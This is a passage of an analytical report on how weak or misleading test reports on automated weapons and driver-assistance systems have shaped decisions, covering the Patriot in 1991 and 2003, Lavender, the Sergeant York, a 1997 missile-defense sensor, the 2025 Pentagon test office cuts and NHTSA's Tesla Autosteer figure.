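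The project manager's briefing also omitted figures that readers needed. It gave the number of Scuds but not the number of Patriots fired at them, though crews typically fired two at each target. The detailed analysis accounted for only about 86% of the 159 Patriots launched. The project manager also did not report how many Patriots were fired at false targets, although the Army had changed the software during the war to reduce false targets. The deputy project manager told GAO that the number of missiles fired was irrelevant to effectiveness. GAO disagreed, because it matters whether a battery needs one missile or a dozen to stop a Scud.

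By the time GAO testified, the project office had recognized many of these faults itself. It had withheld the briefing from Army headquarters, stopped using the spreadsheet as a source and begun a reassessment.

### What the evidence could support

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a later report with the same short title as the testimony, found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements. Strong evidence meant, for example, a recovered Scud containing Patriot fragments, or radar data showing that a Scud had slowed dramatically amid debris. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close to a Scud. The Army had not collected the data needed to determine what happened in the rest.

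So the 9% measures how often someone could demonstrate success, and the true success rate may have been higher. Even careful readers miss this distinction. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reported that GAO had concluded that Patriots destroyed only 9% of the Scuds they tried to engage. This claim treats missing evidence as failure, whereas the Army's laboratory had treated it as success.

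Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and the Patriot's leading critic, also relied on weak evidence. He studied more than 140 videotapes, mostly television footage, and found 31 visible attempts to intercept a Scud. He counted 24 clear misses and two or possibly three hits, and saw no sign that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) reports that the specialists GAO consulted in universities, industry and the Army said the tapes could not support these findings. Television cameras record 30 frames a second, compared with 120 to 250 for the cameras used in Patriot tests, and the two missiles could move up to 70 meters relative to each other between frames. A single camera also cannot measure the distance between them, and some tapes may have spliced together different engagements.

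GAO did no technical review of the videos itself, and some of the specialists it consulted worked for the Army or in industry. The dispute continued after its letter, and seven years later *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still examining the Army's studies and the video analysis. Neither side had test-range instruments, so the data could not support any confident estimate of Patriot's success rate.

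### The warning before Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, ten days after Bush's speech at the factory, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base never fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a timing error that the Army already knew about.

When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and points the radar at only that part of the sky, known as the range gate. The prediction depends on the time, which the system's clock counts in tenths of a second. The computer could not convert this count into seconds exactly, because it had only 24 bits for the calculation. Each tick added an error of about 95 billionths of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud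 travels nearly 700 meters in that time.

The Army learned of the problem from Israel, whose commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On February 11 the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on February 16, but it still had to reach every battery in the war zone.

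On February 21 the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. GAO found that the office had not told them how long was too long. Officials could have worked it out from the Israeli data. The shift grows in proportion to the running time, and the Patriot loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%:

8 hours × (50% ÷ 20%) = 20 hours

Nobody did this calculation before the attack. Officials assumed that crews would not run a battery long enough for it to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, five times the limit, when the attack came, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

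| Hours of continuous running | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 55 meters |
| 20 (the radar starts to lose Scuds) | 137 meters |
| 100 (the battery at Dhahran) | 687 meters |

A crew could reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the error small until the new software arrived. The warning was inadequate because it left out how often to restart. Its writers were also misinformed about how crews were using the system. Engineers had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries guarded the same sites around the clock.

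The Patriot failure at Dhahran is harder to blame on exaggerated success, because a crew that had never heard of the 41 claimed intercepts would still not have known when to restart the system.

### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Patriot systems were used again in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that they had certainly stopped eight of the nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably the ninth.

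On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, received no answer and fired in self-defense, killing both airmen.

Commanders reacted by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false missile track. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. There was no missile for the interceptor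 to hit, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. FlightGlobal reports that the pilot died, and that between the two shootdowns an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

The Patriot had to find nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, which the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. With around 60 batteries watching, there were potentially millions of chances for a battery to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,500 representative flights without a mistaken launch, more than any test program could fly past a battery. Simulation could help, but the Army had only one flight simulator for the newest Patriot's initial operational test, so it could test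 only one battery at a time.

A battery could also pass every missile test and still be dangerous to aircraft. If testers had counted only launches, the war record would have looked respectable, because 9 of the 11 were at real missiles. As with the drone looking for launchers, the base rate made even very rare errors likely to affect some aircraft.

### How far overstated success was to blame

Hawley gives the most direct account of how the 1991 record affected the Army. In the late 1970s and early 1980s he worked on studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, because its rules worked badly in ambiguous situations. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where much less could be mistaken for a target. The Army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley writes that after 1991,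 self-congratulation led to complacency, which led to "unwarranted trust" in the mode. The Army then assigned less experienced crews and cut their training.

As early as 1992, Hawley warned the Army in a paper about its use of the automatic mode. An investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. But the paper drew on research into how people supervise automation. Boredom, poor vigilance and inadequate training would have been problems even if the Army had reported its Scud kills accurately.

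The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) supports Hawley on one point, crew training. It found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it counted this training as a contributory factor. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, but unlike Hawley, it explained this as a way of working suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted.

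The British investigators also found many causes that had little to do with trust:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the crew did not know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A working encrypted reply would have prevented the launch.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
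- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it.
- Planners had not taken the Patriots' positions into account when they set the route back to base.

Some of the relevant results were available and not overstated, but people did not act on the danger they showed. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the board remained puzzled why nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that operational tests after 1991 produced some of the same kinds of incidents that later occurred in the war.

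Overtrust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well than the Tornado shootdown. By April 2 commanders no longer trusted the Patriot to fire on its own, so they had put the launchers on standby. The precaution failed because an officer misunderstood how the standby order and the automatic mode worked together. Hawley blames the command climate and exaggerated beliefs about the system's reliability for both shootdowns, but better knowledge of the controls might have saved the F/A-18 even if those beliefs had persisted.

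GAO and Hildreth had publicly challenged the 1991 figures by 1992, and in January 2001 the departing defense secretary, William Cohen, said that the Patriot "didn't work". If the old claims still shaped crews' training in 2003, they did so 11 years after auditors had discredited them. That is possible, since a course can stay in use long after the briefing that inspired it, but only Hawley's testimony connects the claims to the training. Crews also had other reasons to trust the system, because the Army had new interceptors by 2003. And the Army had a separate reason to move toward the automatic mode after 1991, because it now expected to face ballistic missiles that crews could not engage by hand.

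The stronger criticism of the 1991 reports is that the project manager left out information about false targets. This would have been more useful than even an accurate count of Scuds destroyed, which would not have shown how often the Patriot mistook something else for a missile. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode. A report investigating these would have given the Army a reason, before 2003, to restrict the mode or train crews to question it.

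After the second shootdown, commanders went from trusting the Patriot too much to distrusting it. The Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

### Lavender and the 90% sample

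A more recent case, if the reporting is right, links a test result more directly to reliance. Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rates people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. It recommends people as targets but is not itself a weapon, because officers approve the strikes and aircraft carry them out.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by the Lavender system and found that it had identified Hamas affiliation with 90% accuracy. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.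 At its peak, Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

The Israeli military denies this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. However, +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, though he stressed that people make the final decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

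If the sources are right, the checkers drew their sample at random from the people Lavender had marked, so the 90% directly measured the share of its recommendations that were correct. A sample of 300 people would have had a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points either way. But even if the 90% held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been marked in error.

The accuracy measured in the sample may not have held in use. One senior officer said that on days with too few targets, the army lowered the score a person needed to qualify. A lower score adds people the system rates as less likely to be militants, so a sample taken at a higher score is a poor guide to accuracy for them. It was also unclear what counted as a correct answer. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data counted some civil defense workers as Hamas operatives.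 "Affiliation with Hamas" is also a looser standard than membership of its military wing, the group the system was supposed to find. The army also could not use the sample to estimate how many other people a strike would kill. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

Some of the officers seem to have understood the 90% figure. One said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", and another defended accepting the errors because checking every junior militant would take too much time. An officer who knows that one target in ten is wrong and orders the strike anyway may be making a terrible decision, but does not necessarily trust the machine too much. A better report would change that officer's mind only if it showed more errors, or more deaths, than the officer was willing to accept.

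## How do weapons buyers come to act on weak or missing reports?

Officials who buy weapons often have to commit money before the most informative tests take place. People who want the program to continue often write or summarize the reports that officials do receive. The public record of how this happens is unusually detailed for two American programs, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun of the 1980s and a missile-defense sensor that flew in 1997. Both relied on computers to tell targets from other objects, though neither was a fully autonomous weapon.

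### When the report reaches the buyer

A conventional US weapons program moves from development to a small production run, then to full production. The law requires the Pentagon test office's report on a major program before full production, but the small run can start without it, partly because testers need production-standard weapons to test. By the time the report arrives, the government has a working factory, signed contracts and military units that expect the weapon, so the findings have to be bad enough to outweigh all of these.

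A service can also field weapons from the small run. The U.S. Code then requires the test office to report as soon as practicable after the decision to field them, which is too late to inform that decision.

Even a report that arrives on time may be of little use. GAO's *The Army Needs More Comprehensive Evaluations* (1984) drew on interviews with scores of Army decision-makers, project managers and testers. Most of the decision-makers thought the evaluations were too narrow. The evaluators seldom did more than recite test results, and did not explain what would happen if the Army fielded a weapon before fixing its faults. Several organizations each evaluated part of a weapon, and nobody combined their findings. The project manager, who was responsible for keeping the program on schedule, gave the account of the weapon as a whole.

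In 2015, Congress created a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. A service can use it to build a prototype and demonstrate it in an operational setting within five years, or to start producing a proven design within six months and finish fielding it within five years. The law does not class these programs as major, however much they cost, so the ban on full production without the test office's report does not automatically apply. The service still has to show that the system works, but the test office approves the plans and makes its own assessment only if it decides to oversee the program.

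In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), test office staff say the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. GAO's summary names no program that has avoided tests this way, but GAO suggests considering whether the test office should be explicitly required to oversee middle-tier programs in some form.

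### Approval and legal review of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons face an additional check under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09). The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they need evidence that the weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. If the system's behavior later changes, for instance because it keeps learning, it must go through testing again.

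Lawyers also review whether the weapon and its intended use comply with the law of war. They depend on test reports because a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be unlawful to use among civilians. Suppose an army wanted to let the launcher-hunting drone from the earlier example attack on its own. The army's lawyers would need to know that only 9% of the drone's alarms on a real road are correct. A report that gave them the 97% from the test instead could lead them to approve a use they would otherwise reject.

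The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks. The exemption probably covers an air defense battery in automatic mode, though such a battery still needs testing and a legal review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help programs through the process, but imposed no major new limits.

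On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public text.

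### The Sergeant York

The Army wanted the Sergeant York to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The weapon had a crew of three and two 40 mm guns, directed by a radar and a computer, on a tank chassis. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion and to have the first unit ready in six and a half years, about half the usual time. To save time, it planned to test less before production. It also limited its officials' contact with the two competing contractors, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics.

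Ford won the Sergeant York gun contract in 1981 with prototypes that still had numerous faults. The contract gave the Army three annual options to buy guns at fixed prices, on set dates that did not depend on how the gun performed. GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982), published three months before the first option fell due, said that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun's potential. The Army bought 50 anyway. It then tried three times to show that the prototype was ready for production, but its own test agencies judged it unsuitable for testing and stopped the reliability test. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) urged the Army to confirm the gun's reliability before using the second option, but the Army went on to buy another 96.

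The Army's operational testers reported many of the gun's faults, but they did not estimate how much repairs would cost or how many more enemy aircraft would get through if the faults were not repaired. GAO concluded that the testers' report was too limited to weigh against the arguments for starting production. The report was inadequate in the sense used earlier, and the Army could have remedied this by further analyzing data it already had.

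In 1984 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, put off the third purchase until the Army had tested production guns properly. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports that in the developmental tests that followed, the gun met or exceeded 141 of 163 contract specifications, or 87%. That percentage gives every specification the same weight, but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. The machinery that turned and aimed the gun was supposed to run for 260 hours between failures but ran for 36. The radar system also failed to identify some incoming objects correctly.

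The operational test in the spring of 1985 was the first attempt to see how the gun would perform in a realistic battle. The Army ran 51 valid 30-minute trials and compared troops' losses when the new gun protected them with their losses when the older Vulcan gun did. Four groups then evaluated the results.

| Evaluator | Treatment of the trials | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation center | Gave most weight to the 1,200 or more chances the gun had to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
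| Army operational test agency | Left out trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the Army's criteria, though the criteria had limitations |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Relied on the trial results and did not mention the limitations | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| Pentagon test office | Reviewed the same data independently | Ineffective, unsuitable for combat and only marginally better than existing weapons |

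The Army's verdict became more favorable as it moved up the chain of command. The Pentagon disputed this reading, telling GAO that the three Army evaluations were parts of one process and that the last team had more data and better technical analysis than the first. Even so, the official Army position left out a limitation of the criteria that the Army's own test agency had acknowledged.

The Army and the test office also disagreed about what counted as success. Even if the gun was better than the Vulcan, it was not necessarily good enough, because helicopters could stay outside its range and still destroy the troops it was protecting. The gun was also available at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. The Army's test agency estimated that counting time spent waiting for parts and paperwork would lower the figure to 33%.

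Weinberger accepted the test office's assessment and canceled the program on August 27, 1985. This second opinion on the same data changed the decision, but by then the Army had ordered 146 guns at target prices of $789 million, and Ford had delivered 64. The test office's evidence also had weaknesses. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that its director, John Krings, had described "significant" limits on the live-fire trials a few weeks before the cancellation.

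Even with tests cut, the program was three and a half years behind schedule when Weinberger canceled it. The Army then expected the first unit in March 1987, which was still faster than the 12-year average for seven comparable weapons. One reason for the delay was that the program had lost its first year's production money, partly because the people deciding on the budget had too little information about the gun's performance and progress. The Army used a similar strategy for its Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in about six years, but the launcher was a simpler weapon that did not have to find or hit moving targets. Unlike the original plan for the Sergeant York, its schedule also included an operational test of production launchers before full production.

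### The 1997 sensor flight

In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing a kill vehicle, a device that would destroy a nuclear warhead in space by colliding with it. An attacker could release decoys alongside the warhead, so the vehicle needed an infrared sensor to observe the objects and software to pick out the warhead. Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build the vehicle, and TRW wrote Boeing's software. In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's sensor past a mock warhead and several decoys. Afterward, TRW ran its software on the recorded signals to see whether it would identify the mock warhead.

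The project office received the first two written reports in August. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) compares them with the test data and with what the two companies disclosed later.

| Boeing and TRW's account in August 1997 | Test data and later disclosures |
|---|---|
| The sensor's performance was "excellent" | It raised more than 200 times as many false alarms as Boeing's own limit allowed, and never cooled to the intended temperature |
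| The sensor met its requirement for detecting targets | In December the companies described its probability of detection as lower than expected |
| The software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys | In April 1998 they disclosed that TRW had used only about a third of the recorded signals |

The companies disclosed some of the problems in August. The main text of the longer report covered the false alarms, the cooling problem and a noisy power supply, but its summary called the sensor's performance excellent. This is the misleading kind of report described earlier, in which the summary claims more than the data support. Boeing defended the word by telling GAO that the sensor had produced useful data at temperatures 20% to 30% above the target, and that Boeing knew of no other sensor that could have done so. That may be impressive engineering, but few readers would understand "excellent"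 to mean that the sensor did well for one that was too hot.

The missing two-thirds of the signals matter more because they bear on the central claim. TRW said most came from early in the flight, when the changing temperature interrupted the data and would have forced the software to start again. Boeing said signals from the last few seconds were blurred. GAO could not confirm that TRW had left out only blurred signals. When TRW later analyzed a few more seconds, the software began to rank one decoy higher but still ranked the mock warhead first. TRW told GAO that a newer version of the software had also picked the warhead from an expanded set of signals, but GAO found no such analysis in the August report.

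The software also relied on advance knowledge of the targets, which an enemy would not provide. TRW had used that knowledge to describe how each object should look, and the software compared the objects with those descriptions. Two outside groups checked the software. Nichols Research, a contractor to the project office, found that it met Boeing's requirements in 45 of 48 simulated attacks, but Nichols had chosen simple attacks and given the software perfect descriptions. Scientists from three federally funded research centers then checked it using real flight signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed. They confirmed TRW's result but warned that performance could fall sharply if the descriptions were wrong. Neither group ran the software on the raw flight data, and neither did GAO, so nobody independent of the companies had established whether the software really chose the warhead.

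Officials planned the flight as an early experiment and did not intend to award a contract based on it, so it would be wrong to conclude that a flattering report sold the Pentagon a bad sensor. In 1998 Boeing took charge of the entire missile-defense program and chose Raytheon's vehicle, and the Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's own vehicle in 2000. When GAO published its findings, a Pentagon spokesman told HeraldNet that the report did not matter because the hardware had been out of the program for more than four years. GAO also found that the reports together gave the project office and Nichols enough information to understand the main results.

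The weak reporting had more effect on people further from the project. The project office judged the problems normal and easy to correct, and did not pass on what the companies had told it orally. Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, had sued the company, alleging that it misled the government about the software. The Justice Department relied mainly on the two outside evaluations when it declined to join the case in 1999. An Army legal agency also recommended against joining, though its attorney had read neither evaluation.

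GAO's account is contested. Subrata Ghoshroy (2005), its lead technical analyst on the review, told Congress that GAO had favored the contractors and relied on an oral disclosure from late August 1997 that probably never took place. GAO had acknowledged that nobody could document this disclosure. According to Ghoshroy, GAO's inspector general looked into the complaint and reported only minor problems, but did not examine the technical conclusions.

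### Buying drones now

The Pentagon has more reason to hurry with drones than it had with the Sergeant York, because designs and countermeasures can change within months. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot drones down. Officials must reuse test results that another service or agency has already accepted for the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue an interim approval while others complete the paperwork. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

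Much of this is sensible, because two services gain little by repeating the same safety review, and the memo allows a new one if a material change to the system creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of waiting, which a test report rarely covers. But reuse makes the original report more important, because an omission can now mislead several buyers instead of one. A result from a desert range may not hold in a port full of civilian radio traffic, even if the drones are the same. The memo also requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. An official with a thin report and a doubt that is hard to put into words may find it easier to approve the request.

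Another Pentagon initiative, Project Agincourt, aims to buy autonomous systems based on how they perform with units. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as promising that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones to buy in quantity. Exercises with ordinary troops can expose problems that a specification test would miss, as they did with the Sergeant York. But they produce useful evidence only if someone records the conditions, the attempts and the failures. The Patriot was used extensively in combat in 1991, yet the Army still could not work out how often it had succeeded.

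The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen uncrewed boats running software from Anduril, an American weapons company, had failed during a Navy exercise off California that May. Sailors warned afterward of safety violations and a risk to life. Anduril replied that such setbacks are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws in its technology. It has a point, since engineers test to find faults, and a company that never reported a failure would deserve less trust. But to decide whether to buy the boats, the Navy needs to know what caused the failures and whether the corrected software has since passed the same exercise. Legislators and the public learned of the failures from a newspaper instead of a published evaluation.

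### Incentives, expertise and access

Sellers gain from a favorable report, and contracts can strengthen that incentive by rewarding the wrong result. Ford's warranty required it to correct any failure to meet the Sergeant York gun's specifications at no extra cost to the Army, but covered only performance under the controlled conditions of a developmental test. If the gun had met every specification but been useless against helicopters, Ford would have owed nothing. Boeing called its sensor excellent while competing with Raytheon, although GAO's account does not show that the competition affected its wording.

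Officials on the buying side have similar motives. GAO found that the Army was under pressure to buy the Sergeant York on schedule because it would lose the gun's fixed prices if it waited for better results. Only a few people in the Army followed the early development closely, and their determination to keep to the schedule produced what GAO called "unwarranted optimism". This optimism could take hold without anyone falsifying anything, because officials who expected the gun to work treated each fault as something that Ford would soon fix.

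Independent testers can correct for this only if they understand the system and can examine it. Engineers at Nichols checked TRW's software by obtaining the source code and reading it line by line. Reading the code would not be enough for a machine learning system, because most of its behavior comes from training data. Testers would also need access to the data and the trained model, and the expertise to use them. Porter and colleagues found that companies' proprietary restrictions have sometimes kept testers from seeing even software that people could have understood.

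Nichols's work also shows how lack of access can make a report wrong. In 1996 the project office asked Nichols to assess the Extended Kalman Filter, a proposed addition to TRW's software. The office was limiting contact with the contractors to protect their trade secrets during the competition, so Nichols built its own version of the filter from fragments of several documents. It concluded that the filter was unlikely to help. Two years later its engineers were allowed to talk to TRW's and learned that they had built parts of the filter differently. A corrected version performed well against the simpler attacks expected in the near term. Checking the test data more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

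Military secrecy also limits who can check a report. An enemy who knew which objects the Sergeant York failed to identify could exploit the weakness, so the Army had good reason to classify the details. But without those details, outside experts could not judge how serious the failure was. Even GAO's auditors, who had the legal right to see the documents on the 1997 flight, waited about four months for the most important ones.

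### The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work, and to cut its civilian staff. Published figures for the loss differ because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports GAO's finding that the office had 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, and that the order reduced them to 30. That is a loss of 96 positions and at least 76 people. A table by GAO breaks down the authorized civilian positions by area:

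| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Both sources give 30 positions left in June 2025. The starting figure of 126 may include posts that the table omits, which would explain why it is 37 higher than the table's total. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 positions, for a total of 45, which is about half the table's starting total or a little over a third of the larger one. The cyber program had nearly all its positions back, while land warfare had 5 of its original 19. Some authorized positions may also be vacant, so fewer than 45 people may be at work.

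The office also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense writes that its oversight list had 173 programs in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90. GAO's yearly figures suggest instead that 173 programs remained after the removals, since the net drop was 92. Some programs left the list because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed its oversight.

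The shorter list only partly made up for the smaller staff. By the table's figures, the office had about three programs per authorized position before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and just under four in January 2026. The load per evaluator was higher than these ratios because some positions are administrative.

Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. Although the test office is now smaller, the armed services still run their own operational tests.

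GAO nevertheless found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some were assigned programs outside their expertise. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the resulting gaps. Work on a support contract stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. Staff warned that the armed forces could receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults that no report describes.

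These staff members had just lost most of their colleagues and had an interest in defending the office. Their warning is a prediction, and GAO's summary does not link any failure in the field to the cuts. But they are best placed to know what they no longer have time to check, and GAO's own findings on workload and expertise support their warning.

Duplication is the weakest argument in Hegseth's case, because a second evaluation is not redundant merely because the service has already done one. When the test office evaluated the Sergeant York, it duplicated the Army's work by reviewing the same data, but it reached a different conclusion, and Weinberger acted on it. Some of what the office did in 2025 may well have been wasteful.

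The savings of $300 million a year are harder to judge. That is a lot to spend on oversight, but it is less than half the target price of the 146 Sergeant Yorks that the Army ordered before testing the gun properly, even without adjusting for four decades of inflation. The old office would have justified its extra cost if it prevented one purchase of that size every few years, but nobody knows how often it did, or how many bad purchases the smaller office will still catch.

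Neither Hegseth's published reasons nor GAO's summary identifies a weapon that reached troops sooner because of the cuts. In June 2026 the test office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

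## Have published figures misled drivers and regulators about self-driving cars?

Car buyers have no equivalent of the Pentagon test office, so they depend on figures from manufacturers and from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which often has to work with manufacturers' data. NHTSA itself published a misleading figure about Tesla's cars in 2017, and in 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise misled NHTSA about a crash. There is much less evidence that such figures changed how anyone drove.

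### The 40% drop in Tesla crashes

In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, with Autopilot engaged, hit a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road the whole time, so Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, not an autonomous one. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. In the closing report, NHTSA (2017) wrote that the cars' crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after Tesla installed Autosteer. NHTSA counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed.

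Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the figure the same day. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that Tesla cited it again in March 2018, after a driver using Autopilot died in California. According to a footnote in NHTSA's report, the rates covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or the mileage. Randy Whitfield, president of a data-analysis company in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017 and sued when NHTSA did not provide them. NHTSA argued that releasing them would probably harm Tesla commercially. The government gave him the data in November 2018, and his company published its analysis as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

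### Crashes without miles

NHTSA's arithmetic was correct:

Before Autosteer: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles

After Autosteer: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

By NHTSA's figures, the crash rate of Tesla cars fell 39% after Autosteer was installed, but the calculation left out many of the miles the cars had driven. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it, and for most cars at least one of these was missing or the two did not match.

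Suppose a car's last odometer reading before Autosteer was installed was 2,000 miles and its first reading afterward was 10,000. NHTSA would have counted the first 2,000 miles as driven before Autosteer and started counting again at 10,000. It would have left out the 8,000 miles in between but included any crash that happened during them.

| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
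|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

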